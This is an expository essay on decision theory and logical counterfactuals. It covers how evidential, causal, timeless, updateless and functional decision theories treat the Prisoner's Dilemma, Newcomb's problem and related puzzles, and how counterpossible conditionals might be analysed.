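# Logical counterfactuals and cooperation between agents that model each other's decision procedures

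## The Prisoner's Dilemma against someone who can predict you

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what each option will lead to. Game theory studies the same question when the outcome also depends on other agents' choices. Both fields usually treat those choices as things the agent can guess but not influence. This assumption becomes awkward when the other player bases its choice on a model of the agent, for example by reading the agent's program or running a copy of it. Philosophers have argued since 1969, later joined by computer scientists, over whether this gives the agent a reason to cooperate that it would otherwise lack. An agent's decision procedure is the rule or program that takes its situation as input and returns its choice. Much of the argument concerns logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would be the case if that procedure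 returned an output that it does not in fact return.

The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players who cannot communicate each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. Each player cares only about its own payoff. The table lists the agent's payoff first.

| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

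The agent gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the counterpart does. It gets 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. Game theorists say that one option strictly dominates another when it does better in every case, as defecting does here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that, for the dominance argument to work, each player has to know its own payoffs but doesn't have to assume that the other is rational.

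Defection also follows from the concept of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could move from 2 to 3 by defecting. Nor is one player cooperating alone, because that player could move from −1 to 0 by defecting. Only mutual defection is left, so standard game theory predicts that both players get 0 when they could have had 2. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, the RAND researchers usually credited with the game, saw it as a counterexample to the claim that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games. In 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Repetition changes the problem, because players can punish defection or reward cooperation in later rounds, which they can't do in a single play.

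### A copy, and then a predictor

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a version of the dilemma between two identical deterministic agents, each of which knows that the other is identical. Both run the same program on the same input, so they must make the same choice. The agent will get 2 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects, so it seems that it should cooperate. But the other agent is in a separate room, where nothing the first agent does can affect it, and defecting still yields 1 more whichever choice the other makes.

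The same clash appears in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding a thousand dollars and an opaque box holding either a million dollars or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. People who take only the opaque box nearly always get a million dollars, while people who take both nearly always get a thousand. But the contents are already fixed when the agent chooses, so taking both boxes yields a thousand dollars more whatever the opaque box holds.

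Many readers of Scientific American wrote in about the puzzle, and Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) included Nozick's account of their letters. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. Neal's *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) begins from the fact that 57 years of debate among philosophers have produced no consensus.

Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, described the Prisoner's Dilemma as a "symmetricized" version of Newcomb's problem. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two are the same problem once the details that make no difference to the choice are removed. In the version that remains, an agent can take $1,000. It may also get $1 million, and nothing it does now affects whether it does. It gets the million if and only if some process that could serve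 to predict its choice indicates that it leaves the $1,000. The process may run before, during or after the choice, and nobody has to think of it as a prediction. It could consist of running a replica of the agent in a replica of its predicament, or of watching another person in the same predicament, who is a replica of a sort, if usually a poor one. When that other person is the fellow prisoner, the problem is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

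The payoffs in the table split into two parts in this way. A player gets 3 if and only if the counterpart cooperates, and gives up 1 by cooperating itself. Some philosophers still resist identifying the dilemma with Newcomb's problem (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Hurley and Bermúdez), and Neal thinks it is closer to an "impersonal" variant of Newcomb's problem, designed to make the case for taking both boxes easier to see. The arithmetic that follows depends only on the shared payoff structure.

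### Which probabilities to use

Both camps tell the agent to maximise expected utility, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. They disagree about the weights. Evidential decision theory uses ordinary conditional probabilities:

$$EU_{\text{evidential}}(a)=\sum_{s} P(s\mid a)\,U(a,s)$$

Here $a$ is an act, $s$ runs over the relevant states of the world (in the dilemma, what the counterpart does), $U(a,s)$ is the payoff, and $P(s\mid a)$ is how likely $s$ is on learning that the agent does $a$. Causal decision theory puts a different quantity in the same place:

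$$EU_{\text{causal}}(a)=\sum_{s} P(s \text{ if } a)\,U(a,s)$$

$P(s \text{ if } a)$ is the probability that $s$ would hold if the agent did $a$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that this equals $P(s)$ when $a$ does not influence $s$.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates the difference with a sensible agent who can pick up either a one-dollar bill or a hundred-dollar bill. An observer who learned that she took the one-dollar bill would guess that she had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby paying a thousand dollars for one-dollar bills. But if she took the one instead of the hundred and nothing else were different, she would be poorer.

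The causal version can be computed mechanically. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes every variable in a problem as a function of its direct causes and independent noise. To find out what would happen if the agent did $a$, one replaces the equation that normally determines the act with $a$ and recomputes everything downstream, leaving all other variables unchanged.

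Both formulas are easy to run on the exact copy. For the evidential theorist, the probability that the copy cooperates is 1 given that the agent cooperates and 0 given that it defects. Cooperating is therefore worth 2, defecting is worth 0, and the agent should cooperate. The causal theorist starts from some fixed probability $p$ that the copy cooperates. Since the act has no influence on the copy, $p$ stays the same in both calculations:

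$$EU_{\text{causal}}(\text{cooperate})=2p-(1-p)=3p-1$$

$$EU_{\text{causal}}(\text{defect})=3p+0\,(1-p)=3p$$

Defecting wins by 1 whatever $p$ is. The copy goes through the same calculation, and both get 0.

Defenders of causal decision theory have a decent reply. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, imagines a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one is full or empty. The agent knows this without hearing the advice, so the argument goes, and should therefore take both. A friend who had seen the copy's move would likewise advise defecting, whatever the move was. On this view, the people who got rich by taking one box had a million waiting for them whatever they did, and the others never had a chance at it. Lewis accepted that it is rational to defect in the dilemma however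 alike the two players are, and however certain they are that they will decide alike.

Soares and Fallenstein answer that the causal calculation relies on outcomes that cannot occur, because it varies the agent's act while holding the copy's fixed, although logic ties the two together. They concede to the causal theorist that a programmer who can change one agent's code after the copying and before the play should make that agent defect, since the other will act as before. But a programmer writing the code that both agents will run should make them cooperate. The dispute is over which programmer a deliberating agent resembles, and the payoff table does not settle that.

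Exact copies are rare, but the theories can disagree without them. Let $q$ be the agent's probability that its counterpart will make the same choice it does. The evidential value of cooperating is then $3q-1$ and that of defecting is $3(1-q)$, so cooperating has the higher value when $q$ exceeds two thirds. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an artificial agent whose programmers can predict its choice with 90% accuracy, which gives cooperating a value of 1.7 and defecting a value of 0.3. Lewis showed that, in general, the theories disagree when the average reliability of the prediction exceeds $(1+r)/2$, where $r$ is the sure gain divided by the prize that depends on the prediction. In the dilemma $r$ is one third. In Newcomb's problem it is one thousandth, so the theories disagree if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

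Evidential decision theory has its own problem case, the imaginary Smoking Lesion, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, but smoking itself does no harm. Suppose that smoking has a value of 1 and cancer a value of −10, and that the chance of cancer is 80% given smoking and 20% given abstaining, as in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. The evidential formula then gives smoking a value of −7 and abstaining a value of −2, so the agent gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid evidence that it is likely to have cancer.

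Evidential theorists often reply with the tickle defence: an agent that already feels the craving has all the evidence about the lesion that smoking could provide. This may well answer the realistic versions of the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares favour neither theory. They want an agent that takes one box and also smokes, and they argue that even a causal theorist has to see a difference between the cases. A causal agent would accept at once if it could bind itself to one box before the predictor examined it, but it would refuse to bind itself never to smoke, before any cancer had spread, because the promise would do nothing for its health. Their explanation is that the predictor works from a model of the agent's decision procedure and the lesion does not.

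### How a counterpart can know an agent

How far that explanation applies depends on what information the counterpart has about the agent. The counterpart may be able to read the agent's program. In one of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, a researcher obtains a trading agent's source code and can tell from it how the agent will respond to a threat. A reader doesn't have to run the program. It might prove that the program returns "cooperate", or notice that the program's text is identical to its own. Program games make this kind of access part of the rules, since each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then acts.

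A counterpart can also simulate the agent by running a model of it on the input it will face and observing the output. Lewis allowed the model to be a flesh-and-blood duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer, or even beads on an abacus. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither influences the other. If one calculator is slightly unreliable, the connection between their outputs weakens but does not disappear.

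Neal defends causal decision theory by arguing that nearly perfect prediction of a person would require simulating that person's thoughts. If the simulation is itself conscious, someone who is deliberating cannot tell whether they are the original or the simulation, and causal decision theory then recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. The same reasoning applies to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the counterpart cooperates exactly when its simulation of the agent does. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the original or the simulation, and cares about the original's payoff either way. If it is the simulation, cooperating causes the counterpart to cooperate, which raises that payoff by 3. If it is the original, cooperating lowers the payoff by 1. Cooperating therefore gains 1 on average, and this calculation counts only the causal effects of the agent's choice. The argument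 does not apply if the counterpart only reads the agent's program, or if its simulation is too crude to leave the agent in any doubt about which one it is.

Often a counterpart can predict an agent only from similarity. It knows how similar agents have chosen, or it is similar to the agent itself and expects the agent to reason as it does. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a study of whether signals of similarity can induce cooperation between language models, measures similarity by how often two models pick the same answer on a set of multiple-choice Newcomb-like questions. Two models that answered at random would agree about 34.1% of the time, so match rates should be compared with that baseline. Even a high match rate does not give the $q$ in the calculation above, which concerns the agent's choice in this particular game.

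The tickle defence is also strongest when the prediction is based on likeness. Suppose the counterpart expects the agent to cooperate because people with the agent's schooling tend to cooperate. The agent already knows where it went to school, so its choice may give it no further evidence about what the counterpart expects. Neal therefore requires of any genuine Newcomb problem that nothing the agent knows while deliberating, including its own first inclination, should change its estimate of the predictor's accuracy given its choice. Neal thinks that present-day statistical methods could meet this condition well enough for the two theories to recommend different choices, and that in such cases the agent should take both boxes. A one-boxer could accept the set-up and still disagree about taking both boxes.

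An agent comparing cooperation with defection must imagine at least one act it will not take, then decide what else would change and what to hold fixed. A causal theorist changes the act and its effects but holds the counterpart's choice fixed. An evidential theorist also changes whatever the act is evidence about, including the lesion in the smoking lesion problem. Yudkowsky and Soares would change the decision procedure's output wherever it is computed. This changes the copy's choice and the prediction but not the lesion. However, it requires the agent to imagine a fixed procedure returning an output that logic rules out.

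## Choosing the output that other agents' models depend on

The oldest proposal of this kind is superrationality, which Hofstadter (1983) described in his Scientific American column *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*. He imagined a group of thinkers who each take into account that all the others think the same way. If the problem looks the same from every position, they will all reach the same answer, so each can look for the answer that gives the highest payoff when everyone chooses it.

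To test for a Nash equilibrium, a game theorist varies one player's choice while the other's stays fixed. Superrational players require the choices to be the same before they compare any payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose that both players cooperate with the same probability $c$, each using its own random device. Each then expects

$$2c^2+(3-1)\,c(1-c)=2c$$

This is largest when $c$ is 1, so both cooperate for certain. In other games the best shared answer is random. In Hofstadter's column, a trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers and offers one of them a billion dollars if exactly one sends a telegram. Their best common rule is for each to send one with probability 1/20, which gives about a 38% chance that exactly one telegram arrives.

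The players have to know that they are all superrational. A superrational player defects against an ordinary game theorist. There is no agreed way to extend superrationality to games in which the players' positions differ, and it does not cover a predictor who isn't playing.

### A computation in the causal diagram

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) set out to formalize superrationality in a way that would also handle Newcomb's predictor. He started from a gap in causal diagrams, the networks of arrows from causes to effects that causal theorists use to work out what an act would change.

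Suppose an observer has inspected the starting states of a man called Andy and a predictor's exact simulation of him in full detail, but has not worked out what either will do. An ordinary causal diagram would treat their choices as independent, because the observer has no uncertainty left about any common cause. Yet if the observer saw the simulation take one box, they would expect Andy to do the same. The observer is uncertain about the result of a computation, and ordinary diagrams have no variable for that. Yudkowsky adds one, with arrows to Andy's choice and the simulation's.

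A timeless agent regards its decision as the value of this new variable. It works out the expected utility of each output that its procedure might return, and returns the best. In symbols:

$$EU_{\text{timeless}}(a)=\sum_s P\big(s\mid \mathrm{do}(F(x)=a),\,x\big)\,U(a,s)$$

$F$ is the agent's decision procedure and $x$ is what the agent has observed. The "do" means replacing a variable's equation and recomputing everything downstream, as in the causal calculation. But the causal theorist replaces the equation for the act, while Yudkowsky replaces the one for the procedure's output, so the copy's choice changes too. For imperfect predictors, he draws an arrow from the computation to a probabilistic simulation of it. He calls this a pragmatic solution, which he would give up if it led an agent to evaluate worlds that the agent could know to be inconsistent.

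Yudkowsky's version of the smoking lesion shows how timeless decision theory avoids the evidential theorist's mistake. A gene makes people fond of chewing gum and prone to fatal throat abscesses. Chewing gum cuts deaths from 99% to 89% among carriers and from 11% to 8% among everyone else. Chewers still die far more often than abstainers because most of them carry the gene, so a simple evidential theorist abstains. In Yudkowsky's diagram, the gene may affect which computation a person runs but not what a given computation returns. A timeless agent that imagines abstaining must therefore imagine everyone who runs the same computation abstaining, including carriers. Abstaining would then no longer be evidence of lacking the gene, so the agent chews because gum lowers its risk of death.

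All but one of the outputs that a deterministic agent considers are logically impossible. Yudkowsky grants that this is true of both timeless and causal agents. He claims only that timeless agents have the advantage of not yet knowing which of their imagined worlds are impossible, whereas causal agents imagine worlds that they could already know to be impossible.

### Dai's world-programs

Yudkowsky's ideas circulated on an online forum before he published them in a paper. In the meantime, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2009) combined ideas from the forum with some of his own in *Towards a New Decision Theory*.

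Dai asks the reader to imagine being a program, $S$, with access to its own source code and to an input $X$, a bit string recording all its memories and sensory data. The program must return an output, and to choose well it needs to know what would follow if $S$, given $X$, returned $Y$ rather than another output $Z$.

Some consequences of $S$ returning $Y$ on input $X$ are what Dai calls computational. Any program that calls $S$ as a subroutine with input $X$ will receive $Y$, and one can trace what that program does next. Other consequences are logical. A program may call a different subroutine, $S'$, that always returns the same output as $S$, so choosing $Y$ also determines what $S'$ returns. $S'$ can also be less closely connected to $S$, returning only the first bit of its output or agreeing with it on only some inputs.

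A Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy is a program that calls $S$ twice and assigns payoffs from the table. If the counterpart runs different code that always gives the same answers as $S$, its move still follows logically from the output of $S$, but is no longer computed by calling $S$. Cooperating gives the higher payoff in both cases.

Dai treats the universe as a program that runs $S$ somewhere inside it, so the output of $S$ has physical consequences. An agent may not know which program the universe is, so he gives $S$ a list of programs, $P_1, P_2, \dots$, that the agent cares about. An execution history $E_i$ is a complete record of one way that $P_i$ might run. A utility function $U$ scores whole lists of histories, $E=\langle E_1,E_2,\dots\rangle$.

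$S$ usually can't deduce everything that follows from its own output. Dai therefore assumes that it can call on a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that supplies probabilities where proofs run out. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the resulting rule compactly:

$$EU_X(Y)=\sum_{E} M(X,Y,E)\,U(E)$$

$M(X,Y,E)$ is the probability that the intuition assigns to the histories $E$, supposing that $S$ returns $Y$ on input $X$. For each pair of $X$ and $Y$, these probabilities add up to 1. $S$ computes the sum for every possible $Y$ and returns the $Y$ with the highest sum.

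Nearly all the difficulty is in $M$, and Dai did not say how it works. His list of open problems included reasoning under logical uncertainty and faithfully translating preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. He used expected utility for mathematical uncertainty only as a temporary placeholder.

### Choosing before updating

The formula keeps all of $S$'s programs in the sum and doesn't revise their probabilities in light of $X$. An ordinary agent that observes $X$ rules out the situations in which it would have seen something else, then rescales the probabilities of the rest. If a program never calls $S$ on $X$, and nothing in it depends logically on what $S$ returns there, it doesn't affect the comparison and $S$ can ignore it.

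In many problems this gives the same result as updating. In Dai's example, balls are drawn from an urn that starts with five red and five white. Before each draw, $S$ states the probability that the ball will be red, and a logarithmic rule scores its predictions. The best function from past draws to predictions gives 5/10 for the first ball and 4/9 after one red ball, as Bayes' rule would.

The two methods disagree on Counterfactual Mugging, a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin, and the agent sees it land heads. The predictor then asks the agent for $100. Had the coin landed tails, the predictor would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 on heads.

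Dai writes the puzzle as a program that takes the result of the toss as its input and starts the agent with a balance of $100. If the result is heads, the program runs $S$ on "heads" and deducts $100 if $S$ pays. If the result is tails, the program runs the predictor's model of $S$, also on "heads", and adds $10,000 if the model pays. With a perfect predictor, and utility equal to money, the two outputs are worth

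$$EU(\text{pay})=\tfrac12(0)+\tfrac12(10{,}100)=5{,}050$$

$$EU(\text{refuse})=\tfrac12(100)+\tfrac12(100)=100$$

An agent that had updated on heads would look only at the first term in each line, compare 0 with 100, and refuse. $S$ pays because what it returns when it sees heads also affects what happens in the tails run. The predictor need not be very accurate. If it is right with probability $r$ whatever the agent does, paying has the higher value once $r$ exceeds 0.505.

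Timeless decision theory gives the opposite advice. Its formula conditions on the observation $x$, so the tails world has no weight once the coin has landed heads. Dai's theory is updateless, which means the agent does what looked best before it took its observations into account.

### From single outputs to whole policies

In 2010 Dai found a fault in this first version, later called UDT 1.0. UDT 1.0 chooses an output only for the current input and estimates its own outputs on other inputs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives a simple example. An experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. Pressing green both times earns $10, pressing red both times earns $5, and pressing one of each earns nothing.

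The agent knows these rules throughout. Suppose it thinks it presses green on the other occasion with probability $g$. Green is then worth $10g$ and red is worth $5(1-g)$, so the agent presses red whenever $g$ is below one third. If it reasons this way both times, it gets $5 when it could have had $10. This happens because the two occasions come with different inputs. If the agent could not tell the occasions apart, UDT 1.0 would press green.

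Dai's remedy, UDT 1.1, is to choose a policy, which is a complete plan that fixes the agent's choice for every input it might receive. In McAllister's notation, the agent sets its actual input aside and computes, for each policy $f$,

$$EU(f)=\sum_E M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

UDT 1.1 then looks up what the best policy prescribes for the input it received. In the button problem, pressing green both times is worth $10, more than any other policy. A policy can also assign different actions to identical copies. If two copies, labelled 1 and 2, win a prize only by choosing different options, UDT 1.1 can choose the policy "A if labelled 1, B if labelled 2", whereas two copies running UDT 1.0 may both pick A.

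Demski and colleagues write both versions as conditional expectations:

$$\text{UDT 1.0:}\quad \pi^*(o)=\arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}_p\big(u\mid \pi^*(o)=a\big)$$

$$\text{UDT 1.1:}\quad \pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_p\big(u\mid \pi^*=\pi\big)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the agent's actual policy, $o$ is an observation, $u$ is utility, and "arg max" picks the option with the highest value. The expectation uses $p$, the agent's probabilities before any observation.

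Their main question is whether such an agent would ever want to rewrite itself. They prove that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to, as long as payoffs depend only on how a policy behaves and not on how the agent computes it. This is because every policy that involves rewriting has a counterpart that behaves the same way without it, and by assumption the two have the same payoff.

UDT 1.0 needs stronger assumptions, since an agent that expects to meet the button problem has a reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1. Demski and colleagues still prefer UDT 1.0. With two actions and only twenty observations, there are already more than a million policies, and they doubt that anyone could build a capable agent that settles all its future choices in one computation. They want to show how an agent can trust later decisions it cannot yet predict. One of their theorems shows this for UDT 1.0, but it assumes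 that the agent can rewrite only one of its responses at a time and can estimate the value of its later choices very well. They compare making such an estimate to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares recast these ideas as a small change to causal decision theory, replacing causal dependence with subjunctive dependence. Two physical systems that compute the same function subjunctively depend on that function, so their behaviour varies together even if neither influences the other.

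Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, her note depends on the display both causally and subjunctively, since she would have written something else if the calculator had shown something else. Correlation alone is not enough for subjunctive dependence. If her calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink had she bought a green one. A common cause isn't necessary, because two species at opposite ends of the universe could discover arithmetic independently and build calculators that give the same answers.

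*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) applies the same test to predictors. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. Its predictions about blue-eyed people will usually be right, but they don't depend on what anyone's decision procedure returns. A blue-eyed functional decision theorist therefore takes both boxes.

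In the notation used for the other theories, the formula is

$$EU_{\text{functional}}(a)=\sum_s P\big(s\mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=a)\big)\,U(a,s)$$

$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)$ is the output of the agent's procedure, given its probabilities $P$, its observations $x$ and a graph $G$ of causal and logical dependences. The agent's model of the world thus contains a variable for the output of the procedure that is using the model. This self-reference is harmless, because a standard theorem of computability theory shows how to build programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves. Levinstein and Soares summarize the rule as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

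A causal agent that observes $x$ conditions its probability distribution $P$ on $x$, whereas a functional agent leaves $P$ unchanged and uses $x$ to select which variable to intervene on. It asks what would follow if its procedure returned $a$ on input $x$. Leaving $P$ unchanged makes the theory updateless. The formula selects one act at a time, as UDT 1.0 does, although Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that selects policies.

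Parfit's Hitchhiker shows the effect of choosing this way. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy will take a stranded traveller to the city only if the driver expects the traveller to pay $1,000 on arrival. Being left in the desert is as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, neither a causal nor an evidential agent sees any benefit in paying, and since both can foresee this, neither can honestly promise to pay. A functional agent compares what follows if its procedure returns "pay" on arrival with what follows if it returns "refuse". If the driver errs 1% of the time in each direction, the expected loss is $10,990 for "pay" and $990,000 for "refuse", so the agent pays.

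Levinstein and Soares describe a blackmail case in which an evidential agent pays and a functional agent refuses. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. It then sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if the house is sound and she will pay, or if the house has termites and she will not pay. Otherwise it sends nothing. An evidential agent who receives the letter pays, because paying means that the house is sound. A functional agent reasons that its reply affects when letters arrive but not whether there are termites, so it refuses. Homeowners who would pay have termites as often as anyone else, and they lose another $1,000 whenever the house is sound.

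All this assumes the graph is already known. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out such a graph from evidence is perhaps the largest open problem in their theory. *Operationalizing FDT*, a forum post, is one attempt to define the logical version of "do" that the formula relies on.

### What the probability of a match means

The evidential calculation for the Prisoner's Dilemma favoured cooperating when $q$, the probability that the counterpart's choice matches the agent's, exceeds two thirds. It compared $3q-1$ for cooperating with $3-3q$ for defecting, which uses the same $q$ for both choices. If the probability of a match is $q_C$ supposing the agent cooperates and $q_D$ supposing it defects, cooperating is better when $3q_C-1$ exceeds $3-3q_D$, or equivalently when $q_C+q_D$ exceeds 4/3. For a causal theorist, the counterpart cooperates with some probability $p$ whatever the agent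 does, so $q_C$ is $p$ and $q_D$ is $1-p$. These add up to 1, so defecting is always better. A causal theorist can agree that the two players will make the same choice 90% of the time and still deny that $q_C$ and $q_D$ are both 0.9.

Evidential theorists use the probability of a match given the act and everything else the agent knows. For them, it doesn't matter whether the match comes from shared code or a shared upbringing, as long as the act still carries information about the counterpart.

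A functional theorist counts only the part of the match that depends on the procedure's output. Suppose the agent thinks that, with probability $s$, the counterpart's choice comes from the same function as its own, and that otherwise the counterpart cooperates with a fixed probability $t$. Then

$$q_C+q_D=\big[s+(1-s)t\big]+\big[s+(1-s)(1-t)\big]=1+s$$

The agent should cooperate when $s$ exceeds one third. If $t$ is one half, this is equivalent to $q>2/3$. If the match comes entirely from a shared upbringing that does not work through the procedure, $s$ is 0 and a functional agent defects even when $q$ is 0.9. It is hard to say when two programs that are similar but not identical count as the same function, and Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that they have no account of this.

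Hofstadter assumes that $q=1$ for his players. In Dai's theory, $q$ is the probability that the mathematical intuition assigns to the counterpart returning a given output, supposing that $S$ returns the same output.

### Intervening on a graph or conditioning on a fact

Dai's theory and functional decision theory give the same answers to most of these problems, but Dai disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about what it means to suppose that a procedure returns a particular output. In functional decision theory, Yudkowsky and Soares change the value of a node in a graph and recompute everything downstream. Dai would have the agent assign probabilities to logical statements whose truth it has not worked out, including statements of the form "this source code returns $Y$", and then work out how likely each outcome is conditional on such a statement. He thinks this is simpler and knows of no compelling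 argument for the graphs, though he admits that conditioning has unsolved problems and is glad for others to explore the graph approach. This disagreement was one of his reasons for not becoming a co-author of the functional decision theory paper.

Yudkowsky and Soares allow for a version of their formula that conditions on the procedure's output. They did not adopt it because they had no definition of conditional probability that works when the condition is a false statement of logic, such as "my procedure returns defect" when the procedure actually returns "cooperate".

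The forum post *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* treats the two approaches as separate theories, updateless causal and updateless evidential decision theory. They can recommend different actions when an outcome is correlated with what a procedure returns but does not depend on it. The post's author thinks conditioning is clearly better in some of these problems, including a Prisoners' Dilemma between realistic twins.

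The formulas that Demski and colleagues use fit Dai's position in this dispute. Inside the expectations in these formulas, "$\pi^*(o)=a$" is a sentence in the agent's own language that means roughly "I do $a$". An agent that has not yet worked out its own policy can be uncertain whether that sentence is true, and so can condition on it.

But an updateless agent also acts on its earliest probabilities. If its computing power is limited, these include guesses it made about mathematics before it had time to think. Demski and colleagues point out that such guesses can be almost arbitrary, so it is doubtful that the agent should do what it would have committed to based on them. They would like the agent to act as if it had updated unless it has a good reason not to.

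Demski and colleagues illustrate the behaviour they want with a Counterfactual Mugging in which the agent is asked for $10 on heads and can receive $100 on tails. The coin has an unknown bias, and the agent watches some trial tosses beforehand. If the predictor decides what to pay on tails by considering only how the agent would have responded after the trial tosses it actually saw, the agent should estimate the bias from those tosses and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the trial tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of what the tosses showed. The agent therefore does best to update on the same information as the predictor. Demski and colleagues do not yet know how to get this behaviour for facts that an agent learns by calculation, partly because it is unclear what should count as an observation when the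 agent has only been thinking.

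## What it means for a procedure to return something else

An agent that follows one of these theories compares the outputs its procedure might return, although a deterministic procedure will return only one of them. Let $F$ be the procedure of an agent that faces its exact copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, let $x$ be the input that describes the situation, and suppose that $F(x)$ is "cooperate". Because $F$ and $x$ are fixed, this is a mathematical fact, and $F(x)$ could no more have been "defect" than 6288 + 1048 could have been something other than 7336. A conditional that begins "If $F(x)$ had been 'defect'" is therefore a counterpossible, a conditional whose "if" part is logically or mathematically impossible. A conditional that begins "If the agent had pressed the wrong button by accident" is an ordinary counterfactual, because that might have happened.

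Yudkowsky and Soares call reliance on counterpossibles the main drawback of functional decision theory compared with causal decision theory, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* contains a similar admission. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024) argues that the drawback is less serious than it looks, because philosophers already have several workable accounts of counterpossibles and because most agents never need one.

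An account helps the agent only if it makes some counterpossibles true and others false. A functional theorist needs "if this procedure defected, its copy would defect" to be true and "if this procedure defected, its copy would cooperate" to be false, since defecting is worth 0 if the copy defects and 3 if it cooperates.

### Why the standard account makes everything true

On the standard account, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed, a counterfactual is true when its "then" part holds in all the closest possible worlds where its "if" part holds. A possible world is a complete way things might have been, and the closest ones are those most like the actual world. An impossible "if" part holds in no possible world, so the counterfactual is true whatever its "then" part is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) notes that every analysis it surveys has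 this result. An agent whose procedure cooperates could therefore conclude that defecting would have earned it 0, 3, or a million.

The result is hard to believe. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) gives two examples about the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, which is impossible. If he had succeeded, we would have been surprised. But it seems false that if he had succeeded, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured.

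Timothy Williamson, a leading defender of the standard account, thinks both are true. He argues that people judge counterfactuals by a rule of thumb that is usually reliable but fails when the "if" part is impossible. Other defenders say the second sentence is true but suggests something false. Critics regard these explanations as ad hoc.

Mathematicians reason from impossible suppositions, as functional decision theory asks its agents to do, but they accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz, 2018) gives the example of proofs that begin "suppose there were a largest prime". In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so Schwarz says the theory would be doomed if its agents' suppositions worked this way. An agent who supposed that the theory recommended two boxes could conclude that the opaque box would be empty, and also that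 it would contain a million dollars and a round square.

On the other side, *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) considers the unproved equation P = NP, which roughly means that computers could quickly solve any problem whose solutions they can quickly check. If the equation were true, much of the internet's cryptography would fail. Even after somebody had proved the equation false, this conditional would still seem right, and more informative than the claim that the cryptography would survive.

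The essay *Contaminated Worlds Theory* suggests using explosion. If a contradiction appears only when the agent supposes an output that its procedure does not return, the agent could discard every supposition from which it can prove that 0 = 1, and keep the rest. The essay expresses doubt that this will work. Even if the agent could carry out the test, there is good reason for doubt, because the test would identify the procedure's actual output without showing whether that output was good. An agent whose procedure defects would find "I defect" consistent and "I cooperate" contradictory, so its procedure would pass the test as easily as one that cooperates.

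A defender of the standard account could accept that agents need some way to compare outputs and deny only that English counterfactuals express it. The decision theorist would still have to find a way to compare them.

### Adding impossible worlds

Daniel Nolan and others add impossible worlds to the standard account. These are ways things could not have been, and anyone who finds them extravagant can treat them as sets of sentences. A counterfactual is then true when its "then" part holds in the closest worlds, possible or impossible, where its "if" part holds. Under Nolan's Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, any possible world is closer to the actual world than any impossible one, so adding impossible worlds doesn't change which counterfactuals are true when their "if" part is possible.

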